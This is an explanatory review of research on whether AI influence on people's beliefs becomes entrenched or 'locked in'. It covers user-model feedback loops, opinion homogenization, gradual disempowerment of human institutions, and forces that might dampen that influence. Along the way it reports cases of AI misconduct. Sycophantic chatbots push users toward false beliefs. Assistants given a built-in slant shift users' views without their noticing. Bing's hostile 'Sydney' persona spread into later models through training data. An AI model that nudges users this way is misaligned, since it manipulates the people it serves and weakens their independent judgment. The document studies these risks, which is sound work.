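# Forces that weaken AI influence before it becomes entrenched

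## What it means for AI influence to become entrenched, and what might stop it

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text on request. Hundreds of millions of people now use such programs to draft or polish their writing, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), and AI-assisted text is already common in politics, law, academia and industry. Some of this use changes what people believe, value, write or decide. AI influence is any such change caused by a model's outputs.

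Researchers disagree about whether AI influence will become entrenched. Some expect a feedback loop in which models learn from people, influence them, and then learn from the people they influenced, until a belief becomes very hard to change. Others expect ordinary forces to weaken the influence first, as people switch to rival models, developers retire old ones, users doubt what they read, institutions check it, and governments regulate AI. The dispute is harder to follow because "lock-in" has several meanings.

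### Influence, entrenchment and lock-in

Suppose a parent asks a writing assistant for help with a letter to the school board about standardised tests. The assistant frames the tests as a matter of accountability, on the grounds that the public pays for schools and deserves results it can compare. It could instead focus on how the tests affect teaching time or anxious children, but it uses the accountability framing for every user, whichever side they are on.

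If the parent sends the letter as drafted, the assistant has influenced what she wrote and perhaps what she thinks. That influence is entrenched if it persists and resists correction even after its source changes or contrary evidence appears. For example, a year later and with a different assistant, she might still see tests as a question of accountability and dismiss good evidence that they do little to hold schools to account. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a belief, value or arrangement is dominant and practically irreversible. In this example, nearly everyone would think of tests this way, and no realistic effort would bring the other framings back.

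To be entrenched, influence must resist correction as well as persist. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. That influence was durable, but it would count as entrenchment only if the same people would now also ignore good evidence that a conspiracy was real.

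Dependence on AI can become entrenched as well as beliefs. A school district's staff may become unable to produce acceptable reports without AI, which is workflow dependence. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, use "AI Lock-In" for something close to this, namely heavy reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves them exposed when the systems fail. The district may also be unable to leave its AI supplier without too much expense, lost data and retraining, which is provider lock-in. Neither condition implies an entrenched belief, since the district can drop the AI's framing and still be unable to work without AI. A belief can also outlast the use of AI, as when the parent cancels her subscription but keeps the framing. Still, dependence and belief affect each other. A district that cannot leave its supplier keeps receiving that supplier's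 framings, and staff who have lost the skill of writing reports will find it hard to notice what is wrong with one.

Definitions of lock-in also vary. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives become marginal or vanish. The paper's formal definition is the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Formation Research, a small organisation that works on lock-in risk, uses a broader definition. Its founder's post *Here Are The Pathways* applies the term to any feature of the world, usually a harmful part of human culture, that stays stable for "centuries, millenia, or longer".

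The two definitions differ in some cases. If a dictatorship lasted a thousand years over subjects who privately despised it, Formation Research would call that lock-in, because a distribution of power is a feature of the world. It would not be lock-in under Qiu and colleagues' belief-based definition, because the regime's ideas never persuaded anyone. A false belief that everyone holds and no evidence can shift would meet the belief-based definition immediately, but Formation Research could call it lock-in only after some centuries, or with a very confident forecast. Formation Research's founder admits that its definition is vague and extremely hard to turn into a measurement.

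Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A society that settled into an endless cycle of boom and bust could count as locked in, even though it kept changing. But "notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and the ordinary way that history constrains what comes next.

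ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it is too early to tell whether any effect of language models on public opinion will last for centuries. Entrenchment is more practical to study because experimenters can look for it within months or years.

### From one output to lasting change

The accountability framing has to pass through several steps to get from one draft letter to a town's settled opinion: exposure, acceptance, repetition across many people, return into training data or institutions, and persistence once the source is gone. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

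Exposure is the easiest to measure. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined writing requests from real conversations with 212 political issues and gave the resulting prompts to eight models. Each model took the same stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues, even though the prompts didn't ask for a stance. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, leaning for or against on 111 and staying neutral on 69. Some of this leaning is welcome, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. The numbers are also old, as the analysis dates from November 2024. The scoring also misses slant in how an issue is framed. A draft that lists arguments for and against standardised tests, but treats accountability as what is at stake throughout, would presumably score as neutral.

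Acceptance means the reader adopts the output. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether an array of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI's answer. People changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% of those where it agreed.

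Judging faces is very different from judging policy, but experiments on writing have found a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant shifted the opinions participants expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. A more recent study, which Science News covered in March 2026 in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons among its topics. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and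 most were unaware of a bias or an effect. In all these writing experiments, the researchers deliberately built in the slant and surveyed people after the task. The results are good evidence that people can accept an AI's views, but they don't show how long that acceptance lasts.

Persuading one parent changes very little; AI influence gains social weight through repetition. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives a reason to expect a lot of repetition: models are cheap and always available, so people send a wide range of questions through the same system, and any tendency in that system applies at scale. A newspaper columnist can also push a framing on many readers, but they know whose framing it is. When forty parents write to the board with the same assistant, the letters arrive under forty names and look as if forty people reached the same thought independently.

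The framing can then feed back into the next round, for example through training. Parents post their letters online, developers collect the text for the next model, and that model learns that people discuss tests in terms of accountability. Qiu and colleagues have a formal model in which this loop amplifies itself once people and AI trust each other enough.

AI influence can also become entrenched through institutions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "interpretive lock-in" for cases where an early reading of an ambiguous concept spreads through documents, tools and discourse until routines depend on it and the question becomes hard to reopen. One of their examples is social science research in which a model labels posts as "toxic" or "pro-democratic". The model's reading of those words goes into the dataset, and later analysts treat the labels as ground truth. In the school district,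 the equivalent would be a reporting form with a column for accountability scores but none for teaching time.

An institution can also skip the earlier steps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its whole library catalogue to comply with a law against books that depict "sex acts". The model's interpretation of that phrase could affect what was on the shelves without first being widely accepted by the public.

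A third route to entrenchment is a personal assistant's memory. In the mathematical model of Tomašev and colleagues, each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards it. The user's reliance on the assistant depends only on how closely the two agree. If both drift away from the conditions around them, they still agree, so the user keeps relying on the assistant. The paper calls this a trust trap. The trap follows from an assumption about how trust works, and nobody has yet observed it in a population, but it is a way influence could persist without support from public opinion.

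The last step in entrenchment is persistence, and Vicente and Matute (2023) tested part of it in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants who did a simulated medical classification task with help from a biased AI kept making the AI's errors when they continued without it. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, uses the same two-phase design. It counts mistakes on the type of tissue sample that the AI got wrong, over ten trials with the AI's recommendations and then five without. As its title indicates, warnings reduced the effect. Errors that persist in a laboratory task are weaker evidence of entrenchment than a political conviction that lasts for years.

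### Five dampeners and where they act

A dampener is any force that weakens, interrupts or reverses AI influence before it becomes entrenched. The main candidates act at different points in the process of entrenchment.

| Dampener | How it works | Step at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Users move to a rival model, or use several in the same period (multi-homing) | Exposure and repetition |
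| Model replacement | A developer retires a model and puts a different one in its place | Exposure |
| User skepticism | Users check, discount or rewrite what the model gives them | Acceptance |
| Institutional review | Editors, courts, boards and peer reviewers examine AI-assisted work before or after they adopt it | Return through institutions; persistence |
| Regulation | Law places duties on developers, or on organisations that use AI | Exposure and return; also competition, through rules that make switching easier |

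Weakening an influence makes a step less effective without stopping it. If half the parents strike out the accountability paragraph, the board still gets it from the other half. Interrupting an influence stops the sequence from some point onward. For example, if the developer retires the assistant and its successor opens with teaching time, no new parent picks up the old framing from the successor. But parents who already hold that framing keep it, and the reporting form keeps its column. Reversing the influence would mean changing those parents' minds and revising the form.

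On its own, replacing a model at best interrupts AI influence. Competition could do more if the parent switches to a rival assistant, encounters a different framing and reconsiders. That depends on the rivals being different, but Röttger and colleagues found strikingly similar biases in the eight models they studied.

Institutions can do more to prevent entrenchment because they can reverse their own decisions. Some also avoid deciding too early. Because precedent binds later courts, some judges decide cases narrowly and avoid grand theory. Doctrines such as ripeness and mootness also let a court postpone a ruling until wider debate has matured. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to these habits as a way to keep the meanings of contested terms open. When a model settles the meaning of such a term, the decision typically has no identifiable author and no appeal procedure, so the institution using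 the model has to provide both.

Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking, which belongs with skepticism and review, and the growth of model abilities that do not come from human data. Such abilities would weaken the return step because the model would depend less on what people already say. Qiu and colleagues leave open how either force interacts with the loop.

Most of these forces act early. Once a framing persists without the model, improving the model or making users warier of models won't directly weaken it, which leaves review, law and ordinary argument. A force that would have been enough in the first year may therefore have little effect by the fifth year.

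### What would count as evidence of entrenchment

A survey finding that most parents in town describe tests in terms of accountability would not show that AI had entrenched that framing. The parents may have read the same newspaper, used the framing before the assistant existed, or agree because it is a good one. Any measurement of similarity needs a null model, which is the level of similarity expected without the effect being tested, and a single survey does not provide one. A single survey also cannot show whether an opinion will last.

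Better evidence would come from following people over time. Researchers would need a comparison group that never used the assistant, to show that the assistant caused the change. They would then have to remove the assistant or alter its framing, and measure again after a substantial delay. Vicente and Matute removed their AI but tested people immediately afterwards. The hardest part would be to present good contrary evidence and see whether the assistant's users change their views less than people who came to the same view some other way. Across a whole population, a sign of entrenchment would be that rival framings stay marginal for years after the models have changed and the evidence has turned against the dominant framing.

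No study described above does all of this. Qiu and colleagues measure the diversity of concepts in users' messages, and say that a loss of diversity is a weaker condition than lock-in but useful as an early indicator. They also want future simulations to give people new empirical evidence alongside the AI's opinion, because lock-in requires that people have trouble taking in such evidence. *How a Benchmark for Lock-In Might Look* presents Formation Research's benchmark of 489 question-and-answer pairs as at least a proxy for a model's level of risk. The benchmark tests for behaviours such as manipulating information systems to promote a belief. It measures only what a model will output, the first step in the sequence, and not whether anyone accepted the output or still believed it a year later.

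Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide. In the kind of trust trap Tomašev and colleagues describe, the parent would correctly report that her assistant understands her well, even as both of them became more mistaken about what was happening in the schools.

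## The case that AI influence entrenches by default

Qiu and colleagues argue that a group of people can settle on a false belief even if they all weigh evidence sensibly and the AI model they use never lies. The users and the model learn from each other, but neither keeps track of which opinions came from the other. After enough rounds, a few early opinions can look like the agreement of many independent people.

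"By default" means that AI influence becomes entrenched if nobody intervenes. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, a position paper with some of the same authors, that hidden influences in AI development could lead to dangerous outcomes. They think early interventions may reverse them.

### How people count the same evidence twice

In the formal model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Suppose a hundred parents want to know how many points a weekly hour of tutoring adds to a child's test score, and the true answer is 10. They all use the same AI assistant. In each round, every parent makes her own observation, equal to the true answer plus random noise. Her private belief is the average of her observations so far. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the estimate, measures how confident she should be. Precision grows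 in proportion to the number of observations, so a parent who relied only on her private belief would get steadily closer to 10.

Each parent also has an aggregate belief, which combines her private belief with what the assistant tells her. She weights the two by their precision, after multiplying the assistant's claimed precision by her trust in it. Trust ranges from 0, where she ignores the assistant, to 1, where she uses its claimed precision unchanged. For example, suppose she estimates 8 from her own observations, with a precision of 4, and the assistant reports 12, with a precision of 40. If her trust is 0.1, she counts the assistant's precision as 4, weights the two estimates equally, and arrives at 10 with a precision of 8.

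The assistant forms its belief in the same way, from what the parents report. A trust matrix sets out who trusts whom. For one assistant and three users, it looks like this:

| Who is listening | To the assistant | To user 1 | To user 2 | To user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ is the assistant's trust in each user, meaning how strongly it learns from them, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the assistant. The zeros between users mean they don't talk to each other.

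The double counting begins with the parent's next report. She gives the assistant an estimate of 10 with a precision of 8, half of which came from the assistant. The assistant treats the whole report as new evidence, combines it with the other parents' reports, and sends back a more confident estimate. The parents treat this estimate as an outside opinion, although it contains their own earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues think real practice resembles this, because developers treat users' preferences as an independent source of truth and users regard chatbots as objective third parties. If the parents reported only what they had observed themselves, the assistant would pool a hundred sets of observations without creating a feedback loop.

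### The threshold at which the loop takes over

With one assistant and N − 1 users, the loop strength is (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If it is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability of this convergence is zero.

An example with a hundred users (N = 101) and trust set at 0.1 in each direction shows where the formula comes from. If every user's report contains one extra unit of precision, the assistant counts each unit as 0.1, for a total of 10. Each user then hears an estimate with 10 extra units and counts them as 1, the same amount she put in. The loop strength is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. When Qiu and colleagues ran the equations at this value, beliefs still moved towards the truth, but with too much confidence.

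If users halve their trust in the assistant to 0.05, the loop strength falls to 0.5. Each unit of influence then returns as half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, adding only one more unit in total. Beliefs therefore converge on the truth however long the loop runs. To get back to the threshold, the assistant would need to have twice as many users or trust each of them twice as much.

If users instead raise their trust to 0.11, each unit comes back as 1.1. After 50 trips it has grown to about 117 units, while a parent's own observations still add to her evidence at the same rate as at the start. New observations make up a smaller and smaller share of what she believes, so contrary evidence that arrives later has little effect, and the group settles on whatever the early observations happened to suggest.

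The printed theorem appears to use the symbol for the private mean by mistake. The private mean is an average of independent observations, so it approaches the true value regardless of what anyone trusts. The proof in the appendix defines the error using the aggregate belief, and the result makes sense only with that definition.

The theorem also doesn't measure how wrong people end up. If the true value is 10, a belief that settles at 10.01 counts as false. When a hundred users make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out. With trust of 0.1 and 0.11, the equations give a typical final error of roughly a fiftieth of the noise in one observation. If a single observation is typically off by 5 points, the group would settle about a tenth of a point from the truth.

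A serious error would therefore need either early mistakes that people share or a change in the facts. Averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes, such as those people make because they all read the same newspaper. The facts might change if, for example, the schools brought in a new test on which tutoring added only 4 points. A community well past the threshold would go on believing that tutoring added 10 points.

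### How much depends on the assumptions

In the simplest version of the model, all users have the same constant trust. An appendix extends the result to users whose trust differs and varies over time, provided that the changes from one round to the next are small and the loop strength stays above 1 by some margin. The result doesn't cover a sudden loss of trust, such as one after a newspaper exposes the assistant's mistakes.

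The size of the group is a bigger problem because the formula multiplies by the number of users. An assistant with 100 million users would reach the threshold with trust of only 0.0001 in each direction. Qiu and colleagues warn against this inference in a footnote, arguing that people trust a group's members less as the group grows. They note that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

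That footnote matters because lock-in depends on how the assistant combines its users' confidence. The model above assumes the assistant adds it up. If the assistant instead averages its users' opinions and their confidence, λ₁ is 1 divided by the number of users, so the number of users cancels out and the loop strength is just λ₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if users trusted the assistant more than themselves. The paper doesn't estimate either kind of trust for a real system, so we can't tell from it which side of the threshold ChatGPT is on.

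The threshold is similarly demanding for an assistant that learns from a single user, since λ₁ × λ₂ must exceed 1. A sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with whatever the user says, might still meet it. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes earlier formal work in which repeated conversations with such a chatbot can push even an ideal Bayesian user, who updates exactly as probability theory requires, towards false beliefs.

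The parents in the model also never check the assistant's estimate against their own observations, so they don't lower their trust when the two disagree. A real parent whose last fifty observations averaged 4 might well conclude that an assistant that kept estimating 10 was overconfident. This kind of fact-checking is one of the forces whose effect on the loop Qiu and colleagues leave open.

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models how distortions from AI spread when people check for them. The distortions pass through a social network, people catch or forget a fraction of them in each period, and the next AI trains partly on what remains. They die out only if a single amplification factor is below 1. If they grow by 20% as people pass them on, and people get 30% of their information from AI, the equations imply that people must catch or forget a little over 12% of the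 distortions in each period for the distortions to die out, unless somebody filters the AI's output first. Less checking than that slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

In the same model, people have more reason to check when others do, which suggests that a community could stop checking together. The equations are an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they are better for predicting whether a distortion starts to grow than where it ends up.

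The loop can also do harm when the assistant averages people's beliefs. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that does this and feeds the result back to them. They always reach a consensus, which can be better or worse than the one they would have reached without AI. Some weightings of the training data reliably improve learning across a range of plausible communities if the assistant updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly on opinions it has just shaped. The harm comes from large groups whose members listen mostly to each other. Such a group already has too much influence on the consensus, and an assistant that trains mainly on its opinions adds to that influence.

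The model by Qiu and colleagues may understate the likelihood of lock-in because it assumes that users never stop making their own observations. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) discusses a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who can rely on AI put less effort into learning, and so add less to shared knowledge. Kallel offers partial evidence, including a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but stresses that catastrophe is not guaranteed. If the parents stopped watching how tutoring affected their children, they would have less evidence to use in correcting the assistant. The Qiu model also has only one assistant, and several rivals could weaken the loop if their errors differed.

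### A simulation with artificial users

Qiu and colleagues also tested the loop with opinions in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and the single authority they consulted. The four topics were posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the 100 people's beliefs and broadcast a combined view, and the people then updated their beliefs. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite extremes.

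Over 200 rounds, the agents converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they started in two groups, with an average near 0.5, and ended clustered around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions may have produced some of this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, limited them to ten words, and required an unambiguous stance, so they couldn't call the issue complex. In one exchange, an agent first believes that Ginsburg lost her legacy through pride. The authority says her decision to stay reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent, whose prompt gives it "slightly elevated" trust, immediately agrees that her resilience justified staying. A person who held the first opinion would probably need more persuading.

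Because GPT-4.1-Nano played every role, the agents may also have converged on that model's own leanings. A comparison run with an authority that didn't learn from the agents would help separate the effect of those leanings from the effect of the feedback loop. The agents never received new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether evidence would have changed their minds. The topics are largely matters of opinion, so the simulation shows that the agents came to agree, but not that they agreed on something false. The paper also has some data from real ChatGPT users, which it describes as early-stage evidence.

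### Fewer alternatives to return to

People usually need another belief to move to before they abandon one they hold. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that AI is making such alternatives scarcer. Language models learn to predict the next word or word fragment, which favours common ways of continuing a text over rare ones. Their training data over-represents English speakers, richer countries and wealthier people. Developers then reward the answers that human raters prefer, which tends to reduce variety further. The resulting norm reflects some groups much more than others. People absorb it as they write and think with AI, and spread it further through what they write.

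The review collects evidence for several parts of this process. AI-written college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within groups. Writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied in style, and AI-generated text gives fewer clues to an author's traits. People soften their accents for voice assistants. Even those who never use AI may be affected, because people tend to match the tone of whoever they talk to.

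Most of this concerns style, and two parents can write equally polished letters while disagreeing about standardised tests. Writing on a website may also become more uniform for other reasons, so attributing the trend to AI requires an estimate of how much more uniform the writing would have become without it. The evidence on opinions is more relevant to entrenchment. Models tend to give mainstream views, and when users ask them to speak for a particular group, they often produce the group's average opinion or a stereotype of it. Better prompts and further training can widen the range, but Sourati and colleagues doubt that these fixes make more than a superficial difference. A view that AI rarely mentions is still available in books and among the people who hold it, so its absence from AI output would not entrench anything unless the view also became much harder to find elsewhere.

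### When institutions can no longer correct the error

A community can recover from a widespread mistake if its courts, newspapers and elected boards still work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over such institutions without any AI seizing power. People steer economies, cultures and states deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they can't ignore people's interests for long. As AI takes over those roles, institutions depend less on people, and votes and purchases have less effect too.

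In a school district, this might mean that the board still meets and parents still vote, but AI systems write the reports, summarise the complaints and draft the policy. If the board doubts a report, it asks another AI to review it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such oversight bodies to struggle to exercise real control. They also expect competition to discourage human review, because it will slow down the organisations that insist on it.

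Their argument about culture is closer to the feedback loop. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, and communities badly damaged by such ideas tended to lose out to others. AI could spread ideas without that limit, and faster than people learn to recognise the danger. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. After Sydney itself was gone, a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The behaviour did little harm, however, and commercial developers now usually adjust their models to prevent it, so people did correct the problem once they noticed it.

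Institutions can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread the damage, as when the tobacco industry used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also shift the problem elsewhere. If AI replaced most workers and the state supported them with AI profits, this would help them, but the state would no longer need their taxes and would have more power over them.

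This argument looks much further ahead than the formal model, to a time when AI can compete with people in almost every role. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic. They make it plausible that people will push back against AI, but they don't show whether people would do so before their institutions had come to depend on it.

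## The case that entrenchment is unlikely

A skeptic can grant that models influence people and still doubt that the influence will become entrenched. Many of the town's parents might switch to an assistant with a different framing, stop trusting the one they have, or persuade the school board to rewrite its reporting form. The skeptic thinks any one of these could keep the accountability framing from becoming entrenched. Entrenchment would happen only if every dampener failed, which sounds unlikely.

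This argument combines separate work on how technologies spread, how political persuasion works, how technology companies compete and how social movements form. None of the writers discussed below makes the whole argument. The largest part comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Even they list entrenched bias and discrimination among the serious risks of AI.

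### Slow adoption gives people time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage is limited in how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in models doesn't produce an equally sudden change in society. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

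In high-stakes work, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do or what will happen to them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because the mistakes of complex models are hard to catch in testing. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Institutions that adopt AI slowly have a better chance of finding such mistakes before they build their routines around the tools.

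Adoption figures from 2024 and 2025 partly support this picture. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that adoption among US firms was growing slowly but steadily and was still confined to a small minority.

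However, a slow start doesn't rule out rapid adoption later, because new technologies often follow an S-curve, in which adoption rises slowly for years and then accelerates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the current data are mixed. People have taken up AI unusually fast, which suggests weaker barriers than in the past. The lack of an economy-wide effect could mean that organisations are slow to absorb AI, or that the gains have yet to appear. Those who expect faster adoption also argue that advanced systems could remove some of the barriers, for example by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first.

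Averages across all firms are also a poor guide to where AI influence is likely to spread. Adoption is highest in large firms and in knowledge-intensive industries such as information technology and professional services, and lowest in sectors such as construction and wholesale trade. A consultancy that uses AI to draft reports for fifty school districts could greatly narrow a town's debate about standardised tests, even if it were the only firm in the county using AI. A local builder who never uses AI would do little to keep that debate varied.

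A parent can ask an AI assistant to write a letter without waiting for her workplace to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar limit to their argument in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a later reply to the writer Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that someone can misuse AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A framing can also spread from person to person before organisations adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore protects more against entrenchment through institutions than through millions of private conversations.

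### People are hard to persuade

The second argument is that people don't simply believe what they are told. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people predicted. They think this was to be expected, because mass persuasion rarely works. They cite Kalla and Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

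The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier regards people as vigilant rather than gullible. Simon and Altay cite him for the claim that mass persuasion mostly fails when it doesn't fit people's incentives, preferences or values. People do adjust their views when they get new information, but usually only a little, and the change rarely lasts, which is the most relevant point for entrenchment. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* describes a paper in which Mercier, Simon and Altay argue that personalised misinformation has little effect on most of its targets because they don't pay attention to it.

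Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that an AI-generated falsehood must first reach people who are already overwhelmed with messages. It must then convince them, although most rely on a few trusted sources for political news. Those sources have good reason not to spread it, since a rival could expose them and ruin their reputation. People who consume misinformation mostly seek it out because it fits what they already think, and they can find plenty without AI.

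These obstacles matter much less for a writing assistant. The parent asked for the letter, so it doesn't have to compete for her attention. She didn't ask for the accountability framing, and it needn't conflict with her values. If the assistant becomes one of her few trusted sources, her habit of relying on those sources will strengthen its influence. A slanted framing is also harder for a rival to expose than a fabricated story, because every sentence in the letter might be true.

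The evidence on voting doesn't rule out this kind of influence. Simon and Altay note that communication researchers have mostly abandoned the idea that media directly change what people think, and now look for smaller, indirect effects, including on how people frame an issue. Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Adopting a framing doesn't go against the parent's self-interest, so she could adopt it even if their prediction is right. The persuasion experiments Simon and Altay cite also mostly tested single messages, whereas the lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories came from conversations.

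### Competition, overlapping rules and protest

Users who accept a model's framing might still leave for a rival. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2024 that the AI market was competitive. Two decades earlier, people had worried that the early internet companies were unbeatable monopolies, but competitors soon caught up with them. AI startups raised more than $4.7 billion in venture capital in February 2024 alone, which suggests that investors didn't think the winners had already been decided. This is evidence that new suppliers can enter the market, but it doesn't show that their models would frame school tests differently.

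Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They want society to spread its defences across many organisations, with several regulators instead of one, so that a single failure does less damage. The skeptic can point to medicine, which already has some of these overlapping defences. A doctor who let a chatbot make her decisions would risk a malpractice suit and a breach of her professional code, and regulators also control medical devices.

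Jedlička also points to organised resistance. Screenwriters in the United States have gone on strike and bargained for rules on the use of AI. He thinks AI may threaten the jobs of highly skilled professionals, who are often better placed to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines. People may also resist because they feel AI threatens their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Finally, he expects AI to develop differently in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions are very different, so an influence that became entrenched in one might never become entrenched in the others.

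But Jedlička doesn't argue that resistance will succeed. He acknowledges that the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also thinks early choices about training data and rules can leave "foundational imprints" that developers pass on to later models.

Some of the skeptics' arguments also conflict. The Cato Institute warns that antitrust action could discourage investment and lock in the first companies to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation should fill the gaps that markets leave. If Cato is right, governments that try to strengthen one check on AI influence may weaken another.

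### The echo-chamber precedent

Social media is the nearest precedent for these fears. Many critics feared that recommendation algorithms would harden people's views by creating echo chambers, where people mostly encounter opinions they already hold. Reviews of the research have not settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the evidence on the harms of social media more generally as inconclusive and contested. Simon and Altay quote a review by Budak and colleagues, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content online is low, and highest among a narrow fringe strongly motivated to seek it out.

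Skeptics can reasonably take this as a warning against alarm, since years of research have not confirmed a widely predicted disaster. But the same uncertainty makes a real problem harder to correct. When a self-driving car hits someone, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where the cause of a harm is extremely hard to show. They think market forces arguably failed to make social media companies act in society's interest, and that regulators were slow to step in. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Slanted framing is clearly more like social media, because nobody can identify when it did damage.

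The comparison is also limited because an echo chamber keeps groups apart, whereas a shared assistant could give people on both sides of an argument the same framing. We could establish that echo chambers are rare and still not know whether assistants are having this effect.

### When the dampeners fail together

Which dampeners AI influence has to get past depends on the route it takes, though the skeptic assumes it has to get past all of them. In the Iowa library case, parents' skepticism would have had an effect only after the screening, if at all.

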